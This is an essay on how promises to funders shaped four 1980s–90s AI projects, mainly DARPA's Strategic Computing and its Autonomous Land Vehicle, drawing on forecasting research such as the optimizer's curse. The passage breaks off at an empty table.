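# How Promises to Funders Shaped Four Ambitious AI Projects, and What This Means for AI Companies Today

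## The four projects and who paid for them

Between 1982 and 1993, researchers in the United States and Japan began four ambitious projects to build machines that could reason, perceive or learn roughly as humans do. They were the Strategic Computing programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), Japan's Fifth Generation project, Cyc, and an artificial brain that ended up at Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels. Each depended on a funder, which here means any legislature, ministry, agency, company consortium, customer or investor that can start or stop the money. The projects' leaders told funders what the machines would do, and often by what date. None of the four projects delivered machine intelligence, but Starlab was the only one to go bankrupt.

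Overpromising means telling a funder to expect more, or to expect it sooner, than the evidence at the time supported, whether or not the speaker believed it. A forecast that turns out wrong is not an overpromise if the evidence at the time supported it.

### Four short histories

Strategic Computing ran from 1983 to 1993. DARPA, which funds advanced research for the Pentagon with money from Congress, spent an extra $1 billion on it, according to Roland and Shiman (2002). DARPA commissioned their history, *Strategic Computing*, and later stopped funding it. The programme aimed to advance computer chips, computer designs and AI software together, and to connect them into machines that could see, hear, speak and think. Roland and Shiman judge that the programme had notable technical successes but never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. Its managers dropped the weak parts and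 continued the strong ones under a new name, "high performance computing".

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and set up a central institute, ICOT, to run it. The project aimed to build a new kind of computer for "knowledge-based information processing", which would draw conclusions from stored knowledge as well as do arithmetic. ICOT built five models of a "parallel inference machine", one with 512 processors working at the same time. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* puts the cost at about ¥54 billion over 11 years. The project closed in 1992, after its planned term.

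Cyc grew out of American alarm about the Fifth Generation. As MIT Technology Review recounted in *Cycorp* (2005), technology executives feared that Japan would do to their computer industry what it had done to carmakers, so they set up a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). In 1984 MCC hired Doug Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist who wanted to give a computer common sense by writing down millions of obvious facts, such as that parents are older than their children. In 1994 the project became a separate company, Cycorp, which is still in business. From 1996 about half its revenue came from US government agencies and the rest from companies. Its chief expense was labour, and in 2005 it employed 54 people besides Lenat.

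Hugo de Garis worked on his artificial brain from 1993 at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto. In *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, a talk abstract from his years there, he expected to have a billion artificial neurons by 2001. In February 2000 he moved to Starlab, which agreed to pay $0.5 million for a CAM-Brain Machine, a special-purpose computer that evolved small neural circuits by trying many variants and keeping the best. There was also about $1 million of Belgian public money, according to Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia. By de Garis's own account, reposted by Broderick (2002) in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, Starlab went bankrupt in June 2001 without having paid for the machine in full. But the bankruptcy is weak evidence about the effects of de Garis's promises, because the brain was one project in an institute that had 130 staff that year,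 according to Wikipedia's *Starlab*.

### Two earlier withdrawals of support

Governments had lost patience with this kind of research before. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating a small set of sentences, and for about a decade the US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA paid for work on machine translation. By 1964 the agencies wanted advice, and the National Academy of Sciences convened the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). According to the preface to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), an agency could justify such spending either as intellectually challenging research relevant to its mission or as work with a clear promise of lower costs or better performance. The committee applied the second standard because, it reasoned, practical aims had motivated most of the funding.

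The field did badly by that test. Hutchins (1996) summarises the evidence in *ALPAC*. The US Air Force's translation system, with human editors correcting its output, took 109 days to deliver a document, while outside contractors took at least 65. The committee printed recent output from four systems beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and the older sentences read better. The committee saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation, and substantial US funding stopped for about twenty years.

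Hutchins rightly objects to that comparison. The 1954 system handled only a restricted set of sentences chosen by its builders, while the later systems, two of them still experimental, were given unprepared general scientific text. The later work was more serious, but it failed to meet the standard set by a flattering demonstration. The committee's chairman, John Pierce, drew a similar lesson when he wrote that small-scale experiments had "proved seriously deceptive in the past". The committee still wanted some research on computers and language to continue, and Pierce proposed $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics. Some of the earlier funding had already ended, since Georgetown's own project had received nothing after 1963.

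The British episode came seven years later. The Science Research Council, facing a growing number of grant applications in AI, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of the field. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), which prints his two-month survey with replies by Sutherland and colleagues, he found respectable progress in practical automation and in computer models of the nervous system, but deep discouragement in the general-purpose robotics meant to link the two. He mainly blamed the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine stored facts grows far faster than the number of facts. Ten facts form 1,024 possible subsets and thirty form more than a billion, so a program that searches blindly soon exhausts any computer. Lighthill also noted that in 1972 respected scientists were still writing to him to predict an all-purpose machine intelligence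 in the 1980s and machines beyond human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to compare such predictions with the record of earlier ones.

The British academic establishment, including the council, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. How far failed predictions caused this is open to dispute. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows from the archives that the council gave the supposedly independent inquiry a preliminary steer, and that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Donald Michie, who led much of the Edinburgh work that Lighthill criticised, complained for years that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty. Inflated predictions made both fields easier to cut, but the funder's idea of what research was for also mattered in each case.

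DARPA made its own, milder correction. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, asked six questions of every proposal, including what its milestones were. A milestone was a stated capability due by a stated date. Roland and Shiman report that he drastically cut speech research when it missed its benchmarks. Basic research received roughly 60 per cent of the computing office's money at the start of the 1970s and 42 per cent in the 1980 budget. Heilmeier's questions were reasonable, but they also gave anyone who later wanted DARPA's money a reason to name a capability and a date, even in areas where nobody knew enough to do so.

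### Why the early 1980s looked different

Lighthill's pessimistic survey singled out one success, a program for chemists called DENDRAL. It took readings from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments and weighs them, and listed the molecular structures that could have produced those readings, starting with the most plausible. DENDRAL avoided the combinatorial explosion because its developers had given it detailed chemical knowledge, which ruled out most of the possibilities before the search began.

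That became the method for building expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement by applying hand-written if-then rules. One such rule might be "if the engine turns over but does not fire, and there is fuel in the tank, then test the ignition." The builders interview a specialist and write down hundreds of these rules, which the program chains together. The rules and facts make up a knowledge base, written in a formal language so that a program can draw conclusions from it. In logic programming, a related technique, the programmer writes logical statements and the computer derives answers from them. Given the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carol's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Ann is Carol's grandparent without step-by-step instructions. Many such derivations can run at once, which is why ICOT wanted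 machines with hundreds of processors.

Hardware was improving quickly too. Roland and Shiman describe a widespread belief among computer researchers around 1980 that chips, multi-processor computers and AI were all close to major advances. Designers were moving from 10,000 transistors on a chip towards 100,000. The fastest computers still carried out instructions largely one after another. Engineers could see that this design limited speed, and that they could get past the limit by splitting the work among many processors.

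So the optimism had some basis, but the new projects needed more than the earlier successes had shown. DENDRAL worked in one area of chemistry, and Lighthill had concluded that such techniques succeed when they draw on a great deal of knowledge about one problem and disappoint when their designers aim for generality. Machine intelligence required generality, and the Fifth Generation's planners bet that much faster logical inference would help to supply it. Lenat bet on a vastly larger store of knowledge, and DARPA bet on connecting every layer from the chip upwards. A decade later, de Garis hoped to evolve circuits instead of relying on hand-written knowledge. None of them could point to a smaller system that had already gone from narrow success to generality.

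### Four ways a promise comes out too high

Some exaggeration may be inherent in starting a new technology. In *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, the introduction to a journal issue on this field, Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) start from the premise that promises have practical effects. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that many ventures depend on expectations for momentum, especially when investment has to continue before anyone has shown that the technology is useful. A researcher who forecasts a thinking machine is also raising the money to build it. This explains why large claims are common in young fields, but not whether a particular claim was an honest mistake or a lie. The best-developed evidence on that question comes from roads, railways and tunnels.

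Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, sort the causes of bad forecasts into bad luck, delusion and deception. Bad luck belongs with honest error, where the forecaster either weighed the evidence sensibly but was still wrong, or made an unbiased technical mistake. Such errors should include both overestimates and underestimates, and an honest forecaster should revise the forecast when new facts arrive.

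They use "delusion" to mean sincere optimism. People planning a task picture the steps ahead and neglect how long similar tasks have taken. In one experiment, psychology students gave dates they thought realistic for finishing their theses, and 70 per cent finished late. The average thesis took 55 days, 22 more than predicted. A closer parallel to the AI projects is a group of 44 chemical plants built around new processes, which cost on average more than twice their first estimates. The usual remedy is to take an "outside view", which means setting the plan aside and looking at how comparable projects fared. Planners in 1983 had no finished thinking machines to use as a comparison, but the ALPAC and Lighthill reports at least recorded how earlier forecasts had fared.

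People who are optimistic about a project act on what they say. De Garis had $100,000 of his own money in Starlab, which suggests that he believed in it, although the investment also gave him a motive to talk it up.

Flyvbjerg's best-known claim is harsher. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002, reposted 2013) found that actual costs exceeded the forecast in 86 per cent of transport projects. The three researchers reasoned that honest mistakes would produce overestimates about as often as underestimates, and that planners would learn from experience to correct their optimism. They concluded that deception by people who wanted their projects started fitted the data best. In some cases the record does show intent. The premier of New South Wales rushed the Sydney Opera House into construction before an election, on a budget set low to win approval,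 and told his people to make enough progress that no successor could stop it.

The argument does not hold in general, though. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that selecting among honest estimates can be enough to produce overruns. Suppose ten teams honestly estimate how long a machine will take to build. The true answer is twenty years, and their guesses range from ten to thirty and average twenty. If a ministry in a hurry funds the team that said ten, the project will run ten years late, even though nobody lied and the teams as a group had no bias.

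Eliasson and Fosgerau prove the general case. Even if forecasts are right on average across all proposals, they overstate the average payoff of the chosen ones whenever a better forecast improves the chance of being chosen. Stricter selection widens the gap, because a proposal then needs a larger error in its favour to be chosen. To see how large the effect could be, they took 461 road and rail proposals from Sweden, treated the official figures as the truth, added random errors and picked the 100 that looked best. With errors of a typical size of 30 per cent, the chosen projects cost about 15 per cent more than forecast; at 50 per cent, the overrun was around 30 per cent. Overruns of that size are common in real studies. Eliasson and Fosgerau say there is substantial evidence of deception, but argue that a pattern of overruns cannot prove it.

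If forecasts are inflated because funders choose the boldest plans, the gap between forecast and result should widen as competition for money increases, and the funded projects that performed worst should have had the most inflated forecasts. Testing either prediction requires dozens of projects. With only four, the evidence has to come from documents: losing proposals, to see whether they were more modest than the winner; successive forecasts by the same person, to see whether they changed as the facts changed; and private estimates from the time. Several causes can also operate together, since a funder who picks the boldest plan will tend to pick an optimist, who may then exaggerate the figures to keep the money coming. Only that exaggeration is deliberate misstatement, and the best proof of it is a private estimate, made at the time, that was lower than the one given to the funder.

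## How Strategic Computing was sold to Congress

The plan for Strategic Computing went through three main drafts between September 1982 and October 1983, and its promises became more definite with each one. Roland and Shiman, who interviewed many of the participants, use the drafts to trace how a request for research money became a schedule for military machines, against the wishes of the man who had first asked for the money.

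### Kahn's research and Cooper's products

Robert Kahn ran the Information Processing Techniques Office, the part of DARPA that paid for computer research. He thought the tight budgets of the 1970s had left university laboratories with more good ideas and trained people than they had money to use, and he wanted a large new sum to develop those ideas and pass them on to industry. In the autumn of 1981 he took this proposal to Robert Cooper, an electrical engineer who had run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Cooper had become DARPA's director that July and intended to leave after exactly four years. He liked the idea, but he wanted it to lead to products that companies could build and the armed forces could use.

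The two men toured the country to test support. University researchers were enthusiastic but companies were not, and Cooper decided that the companies had "no vision". Roland and Shiman doubt this, because American computer firms were setting up joint research ventures such as MCC at the time. They think it more likely that the firms disliked government red tape, feared antitrust suits, and saw little profit in research that would take longer than three to five years to pay off.

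In his first draft, dated September 1982, Kahn requested $648 million to $730 million over six years. He sorted sixteen kinds of software by how ready he thought they were, from message handling to harder ones such as understanding images. He thought chips, computer designs and AI each deserved funding on their own merits, and he expected only one or two military uses to reach "critical mass" within the six years. Because the draft made few claims that a critic could later have checked, Kahn was protected from overpromising, but Congress had little to hold him to.

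Cooper thought he could not sell the plan to Congress. He had privately sounded out influential members and their aides, who were friendly but told him he would need a clear, hard-hitting case for $600 or $700 million of new money. He wanted to know what Congress would get for $700 million that it would not get for $600 million, and how anyone could tell, as the work went on, whether it was on track. Heilmeier had asked much the same questions in the 1970s.

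Kahn objected to naming military uses in advance and giving dates, not to military uses as such. He liked to compare research to the Lewis and Clark expedition across North America, whose explorers would not have needed to go if they could have described what they would find. NASA could plan the Apollo moon landings backwards from the goal because its engineers already knew roughly how to get there, but nobody knew roughly how to achieve machine vision. Kahn's position also had a weakness, because, as Roland and Shiman point out, researchers who refuse all benchmarks have trouble knowing when to abandon an approach that isn't working.

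Kahn's second draft, in May 1983, gave Cooper much of what he wanted. It now described a ten-year programme whose second half would produce a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and an unmanned underwater vehicle. Kahn also set dates for reaching particular computer speeds. Machines for logical inference, for example, would improve from 10,000 inferences per second to 100,000 by 1986 and 100 million by 1990. For AI he gave performance targets, such as understanding continuous speech from any speaker with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, but no dates. A July version conceded that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs".

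### The plan without an author

In the late summer of 1983 Kahn went into hospital for elective surgery, and Cooper used his absence to have Lynn Conway rewrite the plan. Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined DARPA from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, was known for turning a colleague's new method of chip design into a textbook and a working system. She took a small team, mostly from Kahn's own office, to the Virginia premises of BDM, a contractor that was preparing a bid to provide support services for the programme. They narrowed the list of technologies, strengthened the military applications and made the prose livelier. When Kahn returned, he found the new version "punchy" and "inflammatory".

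The document still had no timelines, and Conway lacked the expertise to write them. Cooper pressed Kahn to supply them, and Kahn agreed on the condition that the document name no author. Roland and Shiman attribute this condition to Kahn being embarrassed by the text and reluctant to let Conway have the credit.

To fill in the dates, Kahn asked experts around the country where their fields might be in five or ten years with suitable funding, and told them to be ambitious but realistic. Most of them belonged to the close circle of researchers that DARPA already supported. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon University, boasted that "the guys who ran IPTO [Kahn's office] were ourselves". These people knew more than anyone else about what was feasible, but they also stood to receive the money. The wording of the question also mattered, because an expert can honestly answer that a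 field *might* reach some point by 1990, given enough money and some luck, but that answer looks like a commitment once it is on a chart beside the year.

DARPA issued the finished plan, *Strategic Computing: New-Generation Computing Technology*, on 28 October 1983. Conway had some copies bound in hard covers, though the office normally circulated typescripts.

### A pyramid and a time line

The plan relied on two diagrams to make its argument. The first was a pyramid. Its bottom layer was infrastructure, such as computer networks and research machines. The next layers up were microelectronics, computer designs, "intelligent functions" such as vision and speech, and three military applications. The overall goal, a broad base of machine intelligence technology, was at the top. Kahn read the pyramid upwards, expecting better chips to make faster computers possible, faster computers to run better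 AI, and useful applications to follow, including some that nobody had yet imagined.

The second diagram was a timeline that ran from defining a project through experiments, integration and testing to a demonstration and a handover to users. Detailed charts at the back of the October plan covered each part of the programme from 1984 to 1993. Cooper saw the work this way, and Conway's team reversed Kahn's logic to match when they wrote the final text. Applications would now set the requirements for intelligent functions, which would set those for computer designs, which would set those for chips.

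Roland and Shiman call the two diagrams "incompatible representations of fundamentally different paradigms". For example, a vision researcher in the third year might find a method that is slower at following roads but works on many more kinds of scene. A manager who believes in the pyramid would tell the researcher to pursue it, but one who believes in the time line would have to say no, because the vehicle must show road-following next year. Either way of running research can succeed, but the same manager cannot do both with the same money.

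The vehicle's designers had a related problem, because they had to start work before the vision software existed. If they could count on the software arriving on schedule, the research was not very daring. If they could not, they needed a fallback made from existing technology, and the vehicle would no longer force the development of new technology, which was the reason for building it. The October plan did not explain how results were supposed to pass from one layer to another.

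The plan did warn that its time lines were not a closed "PERT" chart, the kind of schedule the US Navy had used for its Polaris missile, and it made the budgets after 1986 depend on progress. It also said that an underwater vehicle might be a better choice than a land vehicle. But a member of Congress who looked at the charts saw capabilities with years next to them.

### What the numbers asked for

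The clearest example was the autonomous land vehicle. The plan described an unmanned reconnaissance vehicle that would cross up to 50 km of country at up to 60 km/h, finding its own route, avoiding obstacles, identifying targets and reporting back. It would need an expert system for navigation and a vision system to feed it information. An expert system "fires" a rule when it examines and responds to it, which could take tens of thousands of computer instructions. The table compares some of the plan's requirements with the state of the art in 1983. The 1983 figure for signal processing comes from Kahn's May draft.

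| Requirement | State of the art in 1983 | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules in the vehicle's expert system | about 2,000 in an average system | 6,500 |
| Rules fired per second | 50–100 | 7,000 |
| Instructions per second for the vehicle's vision | 30–40 million in the most powerful conventional computers | 10–100 billion |
| Signal-processing operations per second | 10–50 million | 1 billion by 1986, 1 trillion by the end of the decade |

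The navigation system needed about three times as many rules as usual and had to run through them 70 to 140 times faster. The vision system needed a computer at least 250 times as fast as the best conventional ones. Elsewhere in the plan, DARPA put the vehicle's long-range vision needs at a trillion operations per second, ten to a hundred times the figure in the table. All of this had to fit into 15 cubic feet, weigh no more than 500 pounds and run on less than a kilowatt.

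The plan described a university's cart that steered itself down corridors around obstacles. After each metre, it stopped and needed 15 minutes of computing to analyse the scene again, so it covered about 4 metres an hour. The land vehicle's top speed was 15,000 times higher. At the cart's pace, a 50 km mission would have taken about 17 months.

DARPA estimated the vehicle's computing needs by scaling up from laboratory work. This method assumed that programs that worked indoors would also work outdoors with more rules and faster machines. Yet DARPA acknowledged in the same document that existing vision programs recognised objects only in very specific settings, and that researchers still had to find ways to make them general. Lighthill had identified that step, from narrow success to generality, as the one where AI programs failed. Processor speeds were easy to forecast from past trends.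 DARPA had no similar trend to extrapolate for general vision, but still set dates for it: simple terrain with crude objects by fiscal year 1986, and reconnaissance in a changing environment by 1992.

Two members of a Defense Science Board panel that DARPA had paid for said at the time that this went too far. Frederick Brooks had led the software work for IBM's System 360 computers, and Robert Everett had helped build the US air defence computer network. Both doubted that AI was as mature as DARPA believed, and Brooks wrote that the plan stressed "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable". But the panel reported in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money, and its report was favourable overall.

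DARPA therefore told its funders to expect more from the land vehicle than the evidence supported. But not all of the experts' forecasts in the plan were unrealistic, since DARPA later met some of its targets for speech.

### How honest estimates can add up to a late project

The plan could have been too optimistic even if every expert was honest, for the reason Eliasson and Fosgerau gave. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives a way to calculate the expected delay.

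Suppose ten teams each estimate how long the same job will take. The job really takes ten years, whichever team does it. Each team's estimate is right on average, but a typical error is three years either way (a standard deviation of three years, with errors that follow the normal bell curve). A funder in a hurry picks the team with the shortest estimate. All ten teams would have to guess too long for that estimate not to be too short, and the chance of that is one in 1,024. On average the shortest of ten such estimates falls 1.54 standard deviations below the truth:

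10 − (1.54 × 3) ≈ 5.4 years.

The funder therefore expects the machine in 5.4 years, but the delay beyond that would average 4.6 years. The average delay would be 1.7 years with only two teams and 3.5 years with five.

The result does not depend on the teams being equally good. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof, restated here for completion times. The winner has the shortest estimate, and its true time is at least as long as that of the team that would really finish first. Its delay (true time minus estimate) is therefore at least as great as the fastest team's delay, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the winner's average delay is zero or more. When the teams really do differ, the funder picks the fastest one more often and the expected delay shrinks. With three equally fast teams it is about two and a half years. If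 their true times are 7, 10 and 13 years instead, it falls to 1.6 years, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their own simulation; the original figures would have given 0.7.

The calculation also assumes that the teams make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same wrong belief about how soon computers will be able to see, their estimates will all be wrong in the same direction, and picking the shortest one adds little to the error. This seems closer to what happened with Kahn's forecasts. His experts knew one another, were funded by the same office and broadly agreed that the field was ready. Their shared optimism probably did more than selection to make their dates too early.

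The choice of applications gave more scope for selection to favor optimistic estimates. DARPA picked three from a large number of possible military uses, and it wanted each to offer "a major increase in defense capability" and to make "aggressive but feasible" demands on the technology. Planners were more likely to judge that a use met these criteria if they had overestimated its benefits or underestimated its difficulties. Cooper also kept sending the plan back until it contained the applications and dates he thought he could sell.

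Smith and Winkler's remedy is to average each estimate with a prior estimate of what similar options are usually worth, which is a numerical version of the outside view. Ben-Haim asks where the prior estimate is supposed to come from.

### Japan as a sales argument

Kahn first approached Cooper just as Japan was unveiling the Fifth Generation project, and from the beginning they used it to justify the expense. Kahn wrote in his 1982 draft that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on comparable technology, and he called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". By the May draft, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the main threat. But Congress was much more worried about Japan, and shared the fear that had led to MCC. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher whose work DARPA had long funded, published *The Fifth Generation* with the writer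 Pamela McCorduck, warning that Japan was about to take the lead in AI. He repeated the warning to a House committee and recommended DARPA as one of the agencies that could respond.

The pitch worked very well. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start the programme, and Battista urged him to spend a "substantially higher" amount.

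Cooper did not believe in the Japanese threat himself. He and Kahn had visited Japan and come away thinking that the Japanese were well behind the United States and had chosen the wrong technical path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted. He had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress, and said he had made the trip to collect material for it.

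Cooper's admission is the best evidence of deliberate misstatement in the episode, because it shows that his private judgement differed from what he told Congress. But he was recalling events years later, when having seen through the Fifth Generation early made him look good. Others were sincerely alarmed, including Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, and Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon official to whom Cooper reported. Cooper also admitted only to exaggerating the danger of doing nothing about the Fifth Generation, which does not show that he privately expected the vehicle to fail.

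### Three buyers, three programmes

DARPA's leaders told each audience about roughly the same three benefits, but in a different order. To researchers they put the technology base first, then competing with Japan, and military products last. The researchers liked the programme because its money came on top of DARPA's existing computing budget, so nobody had to lose a grant to pay for it. At a conference in 1985, one participant called it a success already, since "we've got the money". Many researchers thought the claims for the applications far-fetched but regarded them as DARPA's problem. They worried more that the favoured universities would get most of the money, and Cooper answered by promising open competition. Few seem to have asked what would happen to the field's reputation if the vehicle disappointed people.

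The Reagan administration bought future weapons during a very large military build-up. Generals and admirals had little reason to care about parallel processors, but they could see the use of a machine that helped a pilot or scouted a minefield. One of DARPA's stated criteria was that the applications should involve all three services, and the final list had a pilot's associate for the Air Force, a battle management system for the Navy and a land vehicle for the Army. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, describes them as systems meant to appeal to the services. A group of computer professionals objected to "killer robots", but Roland and Shiman think this opposition only raised the programme's standing in the Pentagon.

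Congress funded Strategic Computing as an answer to Japan, and the applications were meant to show that it would get something for its money. It approved the programme in the defence appropriations act that President Reagan signed on 8 December 1983, less than six weeks after the date on the plan. DARPA continued to make the military argument in the next budget round, when it asked for $95 million. Schwartz, a Washington reporter, wrote that Pentagon officials told Congress that men and computers would be "collaborators in the control of complex weapon systems".

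These different understandings made approval easier, but they also meant that nobody had agreed on what would count as success. A better parallel computer would satisfy most researchers but mean little to a general waiting for a robot scout.

### Whether the promises were necessary

Cooper had a good case, because Kahn was asking Congress to trust him with several hundred million dollars, at a time of growing deficits, for results he would not describe. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* argues that Cooper understood the uncertainty of research as well as Kahn did, but accepted that a bigger computing budget required the kind of pitch he made. The programme eventually cost more than Kahn's office had spent in its first two decades, a period that included the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

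The budget in the October plan also suggests that Cooper's packaging protected Kahn's research, at least at first. Of the $295 million planned for the first three years, $48 million, or 16 per cent, was for the military applications that justified the research, such as vehicles and cockpits. The technology base, which included chips, computers and AI, would receive $159 million, and infrastructure $79 million. Applications were to take a growing share only from the late 1980s.

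It is less certain that Congress would have refused the money without such specific promises. Battista was pressing Cooper to spend more in April 1983, before Kahn had finished even his second draft and six months before the final plan specified the vehicle's speed and range. Roland and Shiman themselves think Japan did more than anything else to persuade Congress. The applications probably mattered more inside the Pentagon, where indifference from the armed services could have ended the programme. Even if DARPA needed to promise applications, it may not have needed the October plan's numbers. It could have offered a research vehicle, explained that nobody knew how fast it would go, and given dates only for the hardware. It is impossible to know whether Cooper could have sold such a plan, because he never tried.

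The disagreement continued after the money arrived. Kahn and Conway each believed they were in charge, and for the first half of 1984 the programme had no single leader. In July Cooper moved the programme from Kahn's office to his own. By November DARPA had set up a separate Engineering Applications Office under Clinton Kelly, who managed the land vehicle.

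## How demonstration deadlines displaced testing on a robot vehicle

The Autonomous Land Vehicle became the public face of Strategic Computing and had the most ambitious schedule of the program's three applications. While planning it, Kelly and Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, asked experienced vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable. Kelly found their answers far too conservative. "I took those numbers," he told Roland and Shiman, "and sort of added twenty percent to them." The researchers objected strenuously, and they still thought the schedule he settled on was too difficult, though he considered it too easy.

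Kelly therefore set dates that he knew the experts doubted. Like Cooper, he wanted the application to "pull" new technology out of the laboratories, and an ambitious target can be a reasonable way to push contractors. But the October plan had also given Congress dates for the vehicle.

DARPA wanted the vehicle to combine navigation and vision technology in one working machine, give researchers a test bed for new software, and meet its milestones in public demonstrations. In a demonstration, the builders prepare both the task and the conditions under which the system performs it. Roland and Shiman describe how demonstrations came to dominate the other two purposes.

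### The vehicle started before the research

In August 1984 DARPA gave the main contract to Martin Marietta, an aerospace company with a test site near Denver. The contract was worth $10.6 million over three and a half years, with an option for another $6 million over two more. DARPA wanted a company that could make many components work together, rather than a leader in AI, and Martin had experience with remotely operated vehicles. The University of Maryland, which was already developing a practical vision system, supplied the first road-finding software.

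More advanced vision software was supposed to come from SCVision, a separate group of eleven research efforts that Ohlander managed from Kahn's office. Most of these researchers began work after Martin had started building the vehicle. Carnegie Mellon and the University of Rochester received their contracts in January 1985, MIT received its contract in August, and three more contractors signed in 1986.

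In late 1984, DARPA made this mismatch worse by adding a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one it had planned. Roland and Shiman suspect that DARPA wanted something to show around the time of the congressional budget hearings. Martin had about nine months to build and program a vehicle, so it bought most of the components off the shelf. The image processor was not particularly good, but it was available immediately and one of the Maryland researchers knew it well.

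### Finding the road

The vehicle was a fibreglass box on eight wheels, fourteen feet long and ten feet high, with a colour video camera at the front and racks of computers inside. One program found the road in each image and listed points along its centre. A second turned the points into a path, and a third steered the vehicle along it.

The time needed to process each image limited the vehicle's speed. Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues (1985), in *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration*, set out the calculation that they and their fellow engineers at Martin used. The test road was about 6 metres wide and the vehicle 3 metres, so for safety they allowed it to stray at most half a metre from the centre line. Steering accounted for 0.3 metres of error. Mistakes in vision, camera alignment and position-keeping added about 2 centimetres for every metre travelled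 along the planned path. If D is the length of the path in metres, then

0.3 + 0.02 × D ≤ 0.5, so D ≤ 10.

The vehicle could therefore trust only 10 metres of each path. It took a picture and continued along its old path while the computer worked. Then it followed the new path while the computer processed the next picture. Each path had to last for two rounds of processing. At 5 km/h, or 1.4 metres per second, that left

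10 ÷ (2 × 1.4) ≈ 3.6 seconds per picture.

Martin's software took 2.4 seconds to process a picture. At 10 km/h the limit falls to 1.8 seconds. *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985) reports that the vehicle needed a picture processed every 1.75 seconds at that speed. Its image processor was then almost at full capacity and could not analyse camera and laser data at once. At the promised 60 km/h, with the same margins of error, the limit would have been 0.3 seconds.

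The software found the road by its colour. *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* (Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues, 1987) explains that the tarmac was darker than the dirt beside it in the camera's red image and brighter in the blue one. Subtracting the blue image from the red made the boundary stand out. The software then labelled every point as road or not road and traced the edges.

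This worked until something changed the colours. Heavy vehicles around the test site tracked dirt onto the tarmac, which could then look like the roadside. In autumn, the lower sun glittered off polished pebbles in the road surface. Tree shadows also caused trouble, as did the patches where crews had repaired damage from the Colorado winter and an eight-ton vehicle. How accurately the system found the road's edge could change from one test to the next.

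### Four ways to work out the road's shape

Even when the software found the edges of the road, a flat image did not show how far away they were, so the computer had to assume a shape for the road. Martin and Maryland tried four methods, each with a different weakness.

The "vanishing point" method relied on the way parallel lines appear to meet in the distance. It worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes produced a road that folded back under itself. Martin replaced it with a "flat-earth" method, which assumed that the visible road lay in the same plane as the ground under the wheels. The computer extended a line from the camera through each point on the road's edges in the image and calculated where the line hit that plane. The method was quick, but on a hill the edges seemed to spread apart, and in a dip they seemed to converge. The vehicle's body also rocked on its undercarriage,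 which tilted the camera and caused similar errors.

The "hill-and-dale" method assumed the road had a constant width. It measured the width close to the vehicle, then raised or lowered the more distant points until the width there matched. This helped on hilly roads that were fairly straight, but failed on banked curves and at junctions. The method also needed accurate road edges, because a small error that made the road look wider also made it seem to climb. A fourth method, "zero-bank", could handle curves, but it ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers, and Martin put it off until the second phase of the contract.

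Turk and colleagues judged the flat-earth method adequate for the roads the vehicle encountered and the speeds it reached through 1986. This was a reasonable engineering choice for a familiar test track, but a successful run there gave little evidence of how the vehicle would do on a road with a different shape.

### The demonstrations and the schedule

Martin made the first demonstration easier by surveying the whole track to within 15 centimetres. When the vision software could not find the road, the vehicle was allowed to follow the stored map for up to a quarter of the distance. According to Lockheed Martin, the successor company, 80 military and academic officials watched. The vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds and used its vision for 870 of them.

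That is an average of about 3.5 km/h, below Martin's published requirement of 5 km/h. Time spent starting and stopping may explain some of the difference. Lowrie and colleagues called the demonstration a success, and Leighty and Lane gave the speed as 5 km/h. But the National Academies' later technical history, *Historical Perspective*, puts the average at 3 km/h.

The November 1985 demonstration was harder. Martin added a laser scanner that measured distances, and the vehicle could no longer fall back on the map. It had to drive at 10 km/h on a straight road and 3 km/h around a sharp curve, stop at a junction, turn around and repeat the course in the other direction. It passed but often behaved erratically. By then it was running 25,000 to 30,000 lines of code on ten processors.

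The table compares the schedule that Lowrie and colleagues published in 1985 with what the vehicle did at its four main demonstrations.

| Demonstration | Requirement in the 1985 schedule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
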